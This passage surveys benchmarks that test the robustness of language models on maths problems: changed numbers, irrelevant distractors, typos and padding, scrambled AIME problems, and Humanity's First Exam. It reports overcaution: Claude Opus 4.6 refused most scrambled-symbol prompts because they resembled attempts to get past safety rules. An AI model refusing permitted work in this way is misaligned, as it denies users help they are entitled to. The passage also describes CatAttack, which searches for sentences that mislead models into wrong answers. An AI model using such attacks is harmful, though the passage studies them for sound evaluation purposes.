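The re-evaluation has other limits. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. Some scores also differ greatly from the published ones. Gemma-2-2b, for example, solved 24% of the original problems, compared with a published score of 46%. Confusion between base and instruction-tuned models may again explain the gap, since the instruction-tuned version scored 42%. Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in the downloadable models or small differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

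### Functional MATH and its reasoning gap

Several months before GSM-Symbolic, Srivastava and colleagues reported much larger losses on competition mathematics. They ran their programs for the MATH problems with three sets of inputs and tested four proprietary and nine open-weight models. The loss, which they called the "reasoning gap", ranged from 58.35% to 80.31%.

These figures are not comparable with the drops on GSM-Symbolic, because the gap is a relative drop and a problem counts as solved only if the model gets the original and all three variants right. A gap of 58.35% means that the model solved all three variants for 41.65% of the originals it had solved. A 75% chance of solving each variant would produce this result, since 0.75³ is about 0.42. The largest gap, 80.31%, corresponds to a 58% chance per variant. These conversions assume that failures on the three variants are independent.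 If failures cluster on the same problems, the average success rate per variant would be lower.

Even a 75% success rate on changed versions of problems that a model had just solved would be a substantial drop. The changes would not explain all of it, because some of the original successes were luck.

The prompts also put the models at a disadvantage, because Srivastava and colleagues used a few solved examples without chain-of-thought or other refinements. They expected the gaps to shrink with better prompting. Changing the inputs could also make a problem harder. In one original problem, the solver is given the last 18 digits of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and has to find the first digit. The intended solution uses a rule about divisibility by 9, but a model may have memorized the number. With a less familiar number, it would have to do the calculation.

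Individual problems provide better evidence of memorisation than the overall gap. In one, the task is to find the smallest positive whole number n for which n² − n + 41 shares a factor greater than 1 with the next value of the formula. Some models gave the correct answer, 41, but none solved the altered versions. The formula is famous and 41 appears in the question, so a model could have recalled the answer or guessed it. GPT-4 solved a problem about the two E's in SIXTEEN but only one of its three variants. It also solved one about two spinners but answered that every variant had no solution, which suggests that its first answer didn't come from a method it could repeat.

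### Numeric remapping in 2026

In June 2026, Barker and colleagues tested newer open-weight models on problems with changed numbers. They avoided large numbers so that failures would be harder to blame on long arithmetic. Besides GSM8K, they used MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular word problems. The table gives the percentage of altered problems that each model solved.

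| Model | GSM8K | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma4 (31 billion) | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

New numbers lowered scores almost not at all on the two simpler collections. On GSM8K, Barker and colleagues report drops of 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma4. They measure all three drops from 100%, although they selected the original problems only by whether GPT-OSS had solved them. On all 2,000 originals, GPT-OSS scored 94.3%, DeepSeek-R1 83.0% and Gemma4 81.4%. Measured from those scores, the drops shrink to 6.4, 2.4 and 7.2 points.

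The second set of figures probably understates the drops, because the altered problems come from an easier selection of the originals. This effect can be strong. On MAWPS, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the full set of originals and 96.6% on the altered problems. Changing the numbers is very unlikely to have made the model better at arithmetic, so the selection must have removed many of the problems that were hard for it. The true drops on GSM8K therefore probably lie between the two sets of figures.

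Faulty variants may account for some of the rest, since nobody hand-checked every variant that passed the automatic checks. GSM8K's low pass rate suggests that its longer texts are harder to alter correctly. If so, more undetected errors will remain there, which would lower scores on GSM8K and barely affect the other collections. Barker and colleagues also warn that some replies may have been marked wrong because the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form the program couldn't read.

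### What new numbers do to stronger models

More capable models lose much less accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. They included no solved examples in the prompts, ran each question at least five times, and used a language model to help grade so that correct answers in an unexpected format would still count. The table shows some of the drops.

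| Model | Drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 with medium reasoning | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 |
| Grok 3 | 0.8 |

All eight scored between about 95% and 98% on the originals, so none depended heavily on familiar numbers. A drop of one or two points could also be due to chance. Repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's replies, but GSM-Symbolic still has only 100 templates, and its variants still contain the larger numbers that Długosz and colleagues found. Every model in the table dropped, which suggests a small real effect, but here too the models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent evidence.

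The two GPT-5 results suggest that longer reasoning may help a little, but they differ by only 0.4 points. These models have since been succeeded by stronger ones, which lose at most a few points on grade-school problems, so GSM-Symbolic can do little to distinguish the newer models from one another.

A small drop in score can still matter to someone who relies on every answer. GPT-4.1 got about 4% of the original problems wrong and about 7% of the variants, so its error rate nearly doubled even though its score fell by only about three percentage points.

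## Problems with irrelevant information added

The stronger models lost only a few points when researchers changed the numbers in a problem, but GPT-4o lost more than thirty when they added a single irrelevant sentence. To test for this weakness, researchers take a problem with a known answer, add a distractor (a statement that doesn't affect the answer) and keep the answer key. They assume that a competent solver will ignore the distractor, so they count any answer that differs from the key as an error. This is fair only if the distractor leaves the answer unchanged and a careful reader can tell that it does. The statement about poppy seeds in Mara's bakery problem meets both conditions, but a statement about burnt rolls would not.

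In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, GSM-IC. They chose 100 GSM8K problems that at least one prompting method had solved, and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each. In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, for example, the added sentence says that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. With a chain-of-thought prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered versions. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic, such as a statement of someone's shoe size. Codex solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 problems, though this is a harsh standard because each problem had about 40 versions.

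### GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote distractors that look more relevant and added them to the GSM-Symbolic templates. They called the result GSM-NoOp because the new statements require no operation. The example of Oliver's five small kiwis comes from this set. All 25 models did worse on it than on the standard variants. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models in percent.

| Model | Originals | Standard variants | With a distractor |
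|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o and o1-preview scored almost as well when an added clause required a further calculation, but much worse when the clause didn't affect the answer. The extra length therefore can't explain the drops in these stronger models.

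Besides the kiwi problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues print two problems that o1-preview got wrong. In one, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, even though its output identified the reduced prices as last year's. In the other, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The donation doesn't affect the cost, so the answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

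Solved examples in the prompt did not fix the problem. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved variants of the same question without a distractor, followed by a variant with a distractor. Scores for the models in the main comparison stayed within normal variation, although some weaker models improved a lot. In a second experiment, the eight examples were different questions, each with a distractor that the solution ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models had deeper reasoning problems that examples could not easily correct.

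The second experiment is more informative because its eight examples contain irrelevant statements and show solutions that leave them out. Examples without a distractor don't show what to do with an extra statement, and might even suggest that the one in the new problem is there for a reason. On GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues found that a single example with a distractor helped a little, raising Codex's score from 72.4% to 76.8%.

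Mirzadeh and colleagues released the GSM-Symbolic data but not GSM-NoOp. Other researchers therefore can't check how many of its distractors are truly irrelevant, and they have to write new ones to repeat the test.

### A replication with audited distractors

In 2026, researchers outside Apple repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published problems as a guide. Removing malformed results left 945 questions, and accuracy on these dropped by about as much as in the original study.

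They then asked GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, to label each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant, even though they had instructed Opus to avoid ambiguity. On those 117 questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The distractors that passed included a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order, and a statement that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. GPT-5.5 rejected a statement that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the points total. It also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each".

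This last rejection illustrates the main weakness of the replication, which is that the filter may have removed difficult but fair questions along with the ambiguous ones. Last month's price is no more relevant than last year's prices in Liam's problem, and many careful readers would ignore both. Because the auditor is a language model, it may also be misled by the same statements as the models under test. Filtering would then remove the questions those models would fail, and the drop would disappear whether or not people found the questions ambiguous.

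Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement probably comes from GPT-5.5 being stricter. If kappa was calculated on the decision to keep or reject each question, the difference in rates alone would have limited it to about 0.40. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the main result doesn't depend on using the stricter auditor.

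A set of 117 questions is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not a drop of a few points. For a model that scores 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, or more if several questions share a template. The replication also covers only three models, one of which wrote the distractors. The similar drop on the unaudited set doesn't prove that the original distractors were equally ambiguous, because the two drops could have different causes.

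### Faulty reasoning or a cooperative reading

The replication study argues that the models were making a sensible guess about what the questioner meant. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a basic principle of conversation is that listeners assume what a speaker says is relevant and interpret it accordingly. Someone who hears that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", may suppose that the small ones don't count, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention them. On this view, 185 is a reasonable answer to an unclear question.

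The opposing view is that small kiwis still count, because the question is how many kiwis Oliver has. Word problems also test whether a reader can pick out the relevant facts. A reader who noticed two interpretations might be expected to say which one they chose, but o1-mini simply wrote that the five kiwis had to be subtracted. It is even harder to defend the answer to Liam's problem as a cooperative reading, because the text specifies that the prices are current.

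These views predict different results when a prompt warns of irrelevant facts, because a cooperative reader should then be more willing to ignore them. Shi and colleagues told Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", which raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% but recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Together with Llama-3-8B's failure to learn from eight examples, this suggests that older and smaller models were often distracted by statements they had no good reason to use. The evidence is weaker for GSM-NoOp than for GSM-IC, since a reader who thinks the kiwis' size matters won't regard it as irrelevant.

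In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp by having Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three distractors per template and choosing one by hand. For comparison, they also wrote neutral clauses that contain the same numbers but don't suggest a calculation, and a third set with no digits. The table shows the accuracy of two models in percent.

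| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, without digits | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's numbers | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distractor | 78.0 | 55.6 |

Most of the drop in scores depends on the distractor's content, as expected under the cooperative view. But a number in a neutral clause still lowered Llama's score by 5 points and Gemma's by almost 8, and a cooperative reader has little reason to use such a number. The further drop from neutral clauses to distractors could come from faulty reasoning, ambiguity or both. Qu and Gomes checked a sample of their questions by hand but did not have independent readers judge whether the distractors were ambiguous.

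They also looked for where the failure arises in the 80 successive layers through which Llama processes text. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distractor, and copied its internal state from the neutral version into its run on the distractor version. Copying the state up to layer 22 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 copying had almost no effect. Other experiments had suggested that, between these layers, the model selects which operations to perform, so the distractor seems to disrupt that selection rather than the later arithmetic.

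Qu and Gomes then doubled the output of 134 attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text. This corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers. The result helps to locate the failure, but it doesn't settle whether models subtract the small kiwis through confusion or because they interpret the question as asking for it, since they choose subtraction in both cases.

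### What human answers could settle

Mirzadeh and colleagues offer no measurements to support their belief that people rarely make mistakes on simple word problems, and the replication did not test people on its questions either. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences also lowered people's reading scores, though much less than the models'. Irrelevant information can therefore distract people too, but none of these studies measured how many people would wrongly leave out the five kiwis.

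A suitable experiment would give each participant only one version of a problem: the original, one with the distractor, or one with a neutral clause. Participants would then explain how they had treated the added fact, to separate deliberate interpretations from careless slips. If 40% of adults answered 185 and explained that they thought small kiwis didn't count, it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for doing the same, but if only 2% did, 185 would be an ordinary mistake.

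Researchers would have to compare model and human results question by question, because some distractors are more ambiguous than others. If a model fails mainly on questions where people also disagree, it is probably interpreting the text much as they do. Ambiguity doesn't explain failures on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

### Unrelated sentences and longer answers

Researchers can also avoid this dispute by adding text that is clearly unrelated to the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead a model when attached to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, has one language model repeatedly edit a problem until a second, cheaper model gets it wrong. They attacked 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved and succeeded on 574. Of those edited problems, 114 also misled DeepSeek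 R1, a stronger reasoning model. On inspection, only about 60% of the edited problems still had their original meaning.

The researchers took three additions from the successful attacks that could follow any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and another is "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The third, a question about whether the answer could be around 175, is a misleading hint rather than an unrelated statement.

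Rajeev and colleagues report that R1's error rate on 225 new problems rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 problems to 10. But the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single reply, three independent replies would include at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the additions were harmless. Chance would probably explain somewhat less than that, because mistakes tend to recur on the same problems, but the threefold increase is still weak evidence that the additions cause errors.

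Measured separately, the three additions had smaller effects. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the hint doubled it. The sentence about cats, the only addition plainly unrelated to any problem, did the least harm. It had no effect on R1 and multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's answers by 1.24. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless state in their summary that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

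The additions also seemed to make answers longer. With one attached, 28% of R1's replies and 26% of o1's were more than one and a half times as long as the replies to the original problems, and about 16% and 10%, respectively, were more than twice as long. In one geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens and correctly answered 61. When the hint about 175 followed the question, it used 16,420 tokens, failed to find a consistent solution and answered 175 because the problem had suggested it. Longer replies cost more and take more time even when they are correct. However, the additions may be responsible for only part of the increase, because a reasoning model's replies also vary in length when the question is unchanged, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often such replies would exceed these limits.

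### Many distractors and newer models

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15. A program generated their problems from networks of quantities, such as the numbers of different shops on several campuses. The distractors describe quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, so a model can't reasonably interpret a problem as requiring them.

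As the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, the share of solutions to five-step problems with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy on the final answer fell less. When every step must be correct, a model can lose credit for an error in a calculation it didn't need. The low scores with a single distractor also suggest that the artificial format was already difficult. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with many distractors made models more accurate, including on problems unlike those in the training data.

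More ordinary distractors have little effect on some newer models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the original problems and 96.6% on Golsefid's model-screened variants with added irrelevant sentences, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 94.7%. The variant scores give more weight to problems with larger additions. These results agree with those for Claude Opus 4.6 on the audited questions.

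GPT-4o-mini, however, fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, and had already lost more than a fifth of its original accuracy at the mildest level of distraction. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation here than on GSM-NoOp, although the model that screened the sentences may have missed some unclear ones. Lower ability alone doesn't explain the drop, since Microsoft's much weaker phi4-mini scored 72.3% on the original problems and 72.9% with the irrelevant sentences.

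## Problems reworded or reformatted without a change of meaning

Researchers can also change a problem's wording or layout without changing its meaning. Suppose someone types Mara's bakery problem with two spelling mistakes, or puts the question before the facts. The numbers, the method and the answer of $21 stay the same. Such changes are the cleanest way to test invariance, which is whether a model gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. They don't make the arithmetic harder, as new numbers can, or add a statement that could be misinterpreted, as a distractor can.

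A drop in score can still have causes other than poor reasoning. One is tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A common word such as "profit" is often a single token, while "porfit" may become three, so a change that a person barely notices can give the model a very different input. A model may also refuse an odd-looking prompt because it resembles an attempt to get around safety rules. As on other perturbation benchmarks, a model can also lose points because the grader can't read its answer format or because it reaches the output limit. If the grader marks all these replies wrong, the score doesn't distinguish a model that couldn't solve the problem from one that didn't attempt it.

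### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Sclar and colleagues found that changing the capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could significantly change the scores of older models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of changes on both older and newer models.

The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the deletion of small words such as "the" and "of". Padding puts spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the start and end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The fourth group is paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote by replacing words, rearranging sentences or rewording the question freely.

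Some of these edits could change a question's meaning by accident, since deleting a "not" would reverse it. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 100 altered questions for each combination of benchmark and change. For the riskiest changes, three expert annotators also labelled 35 questions per combination. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

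The table covers six multiple-choice benchmarks on which models had to answer with a letter. For each benchmark, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful change in each group. The figures are the average drops in percentage points.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
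| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers accuracy less. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, typos, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, less than half the 6.5 in the table. Each condition was also run only once, so the scores are noisy, and picking the lowest of several exaggerates the drop a little.

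Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of size, but padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 21 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. The same Llama model's score did not fall when GPT-4o rewrote the whole question, so the drop from padding is hard to explain as a failure to understand the questions. More likely, stray quotation marks or line breaks disturb the format of a small model's reply, so that it no longer gives a clear answer letter. Counting the replies without a readable letter would test this.

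Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrases. Models may be robust to them, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Other studies found larger effects, such as the loss on paraphrased HellaSwag questions that *CleanScore* cites. For mathematics, Golikov and colleagues list several studies that measured losses from rewording, including *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which concerns linguistic variation. The effect evidently depends on the benchmark and on the source of the paraphrases, and the near-zero figures in the table apply only to paraphrases by GPT-4o.

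The number of changes matters too. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos in each prompt rose. Adding more spaces or line breaks made little difference, while adding many quotation marks caused sharper drops. Romanou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with pairs of changes. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

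Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its steps, reduced the average drop for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. It corrected 2.4 answers for every one it made wrong, but most of that gain was unrelated to robustness. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, so its results are a poor guide to its best performance.

### Unstable answers and unstable rankings

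An average drop misses changes that cancel out. If a rewording makes a model fail ten questions it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how often the answer to the same question switches between right and wrong. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y over all questions and versions has two parts:

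Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

Brittleness is the share of the total that comes from the second part. A model with 50% accuracy has a brittleness of 0% if it solves half the questions in every version and never solves the rest, and 100% if it solves every question in half of its versions.

Brittleness was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the commercial models. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each version only once, so any randomness in the model's replies counts as an effect of the prompt.

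Guessing also inflates the measure. A model that picks one of four options at random has a brittleness of 100%, even though it has no ability that rewording could affect. This may matter for the science test GPQA, where variation within questions made up more than half of the total. Romanou and colleagues see the high share there and on MMLU as a sign of saturation, meaning that most models now know the material and differ mainly in robustness. On GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, because even models with 4 or 8 billion parameters had to answer with a single letter.

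Uneven losses can also reorder a leaderboard. When Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models before and after a single change, the order differed in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, is a better measure of how much the order changed. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, so the order changed only slightly. It was between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, which reflects much larger changes in rank. Uneven losses in the table may explain these changes. In the worst cases, padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 9 points more than Qwen3-4B's, enough for the smaller model to overtake the larger one on some tests.

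Solved examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable. The correlation rose to 0.73 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and to about 0.95 for the mildest changes. The comparison doesn't include Claude or GPT-5, so it doesn't measure how often rewording would reorder the leading commercial models.

### Scrambled competition problems

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark by Golikov and colleagues changes the text far more drastically. It scrambles AIME problems and gives the model any rule it needs to decode them.

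Three of the 13 rules change the vocabulary. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, so Mara bakes "not not 48 rolls". Another replaces words with their opposites and defines each replacement in the prompt. The third wraps words in meaningless symbols, turning "morning" into "3(morning)". Three more mix the problem with a second one by alternating their lines, words or single characters, with an instruction to solve only the first. Another three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.

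The remaining four arrange the text in a grid. In the horizontal "snake", the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. The vertical snake does the same with columns. In the third, the text runs around the edge of a rectangle, and in the fourth, it zigzags across several rows.

Golikov and colleagues tested eight models on the 2024 and 2025 problems. They collected 8 replies per problem from the three commercial models and 16 from the five open-weight ones. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, two open-weight reasoning models.

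Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get hidden instructions past them. Because refusals are not evidence about Claude's mathematical ability, the 52% can't be compared with the drops for Qwen3 and Nemotron, which mostly tried the problems and failed. For a user who needs scrambled text decoded, though, all three models would be equally unhelpful.

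All the models handled the vocabulary changes fairly well. The open-weight models did much worse on reversed text and grids, especially where a rule broke words into separate characters. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers fell to 0% on tasks such as the zigzag and the character-by-character mixing of two problems. Golikov and colleagues blame tokenisation, since these models learned from text whose tokens were whole words or large parts of words.

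Output limits explain some of the failures. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B got no answers right and used an average of 27,000 tokens per reply, close to the limit of 32,000, so most of its replies may have stopped before it reached an answer. The limit explains less of Qwen3's failure on the vertical snake, where it solved about 1% of the problems and averaged 13,000 tokens. At that average, no more than about 41% of its replies could have reached 32,000 tokens, so most ended before the limit with a wrong answer or none.

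### Does scrambling make a problem harder?

Golikov and colleagues hold that their rules do not change a problem's difficulty. The rules preserve all the information, and the researchers consider decoding trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule.

Reformatting a problem can make it harder even if all the information is kept. An encrypted message and its key together contain everything in the original, but reading the message takes work. A contestant who had to unscramble every AIME problem by hand would have less of the three hours left for mathematics and would sometimes copy a number wrongly. Golikov and colleagues report no trial with people that would show how small these effects are.

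The scrambled task has two stages, and a model must succeed at both. If d is the probability that it decodes the problem well enough and s is the probability that it then solves it, its accuracy is

d × s.

Even rare copying errors can make d much smaller than 1. If a model copies each character correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of copying 400 characters without a mistake is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Many mistakes would be harmless, because a misspelt word is usually still readable, but a wrong digit or exponent can change the answer.

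Results from the two snake grids suggest that decoding causes much of the loss. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with horizontal snakes and 65% with vertical ones. The mathematics was the same, so the 34-point difference must come from the layout. In a horizontal snake, neighbouring letters stay next to each other in the text the model receives. In a vertical snake, they are on different lines, and the model has to collect one character from each. A person can follow a column almost as easily as a row, which is one reason human intuition is a poor guide to how hard these tasks are for a language model.

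Researchers could test decoding and solving separately by asking the model only to reconstruct the problem, scoring the reconstruction, and then giving the model the correct text in a fresh prompt. A model that decodes well and solves the clean text, but fails when it has to do both at once, would have the weakness that Golikov and colleagues describe, in which decoding disrupts the reasoning that follows.

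Golikov and colleagues tried to isolate that weakness without scrambling. They put several unrelated problems in a single prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem as the sequence grew. The commercial models held up better, but they were tested only on single problems and on sequences of four.

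They attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. In the models they examined, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems while the model worked on the last one. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since attention to irrelevant text may be harmless. Accuracy may also fall because models write shorter solutions to later problems or run out of space, even with a higher limit of 128,000 tokens. A more direct test would be to block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

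Despite these doubts about the drops, the result for GPT-5.4 is informative. It solved almost as many scrambled problems as original ones, even though scrambling adds work, so its success doesn't depend on the usual layout. It could still depend on having seen the problems before, since both exams had been public for some time. A model that recognised a famous problem from a few decoded phrases could recall the answer without decoding the rest.

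### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 the best models could solve very hard problems, and Google DeepMind built a benchmark to test whether they could answer easy questions correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts. In one, models see a row of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

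The prompts in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. New objects can change the answer, so the exam is not limited to changes that preserve meaning. It also has models attempt each prompt more than once.

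The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the exam's main measure, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass⁴, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, from a low of 80.5% to a high of 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

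These scores are higher than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would get all 16 answers right 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶), and one that is right 98% of the time would do so 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which would give it about 70% on the family measure if its errors were independent. It scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in certain families.

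The scoring details make it possible to estimate how many. No whole number of families out of 136 comes to 92.4%, so the measure must give partial credit. Faisal reports six attempts per prompt, and the score for four attempts is probably an average over all possible groups of four, as in the formula for all-k success. If one of the six replies to a prompt is wrong, 5 of the 15 groups contain only correct replies. A single mistake among a family's 24 replies would then cut the family's credit from 1 to 1/3.

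GPT-6.2 Astra attempted each of the 544 prompts six times, and about 72 of its 3,264 replies were wrong. It lost 7.6% of the available credit, equivalent to the full credit for 10.3 families. Under this method, a family with any mistake loses between two-thirds and all of its credit, so the mistakes came from between 11 and 15 families. The model made no errors on the other 121 or more, so a user would find it almost perfectly reliable on most kinds of question in the exam but quite unreliable on a few.

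The top five models also scored 100% on a lenient measure that credits a family if the model solves it at least once. Their failures were therefore on tasks they can sometimes do. But the 16 answers mix repeated attempts with changed questions, so the family score alone doesn't show whether the changes caused any of the failures. A model that sometimes miscounts the same mugs in the same picture would also lose credit.

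### Selected questions and human errors

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd, and they kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The same models would probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions chosen without this filter.

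People made mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, although their figures also cover the variants. It is therefore unclear whether a person would do better than the models on 16 answers in a row. If human errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy per answer would give about a 21% chance of getting all 16 right, but people may make fewer mistakes when they know that every answer counts, and their errors probably cluster.

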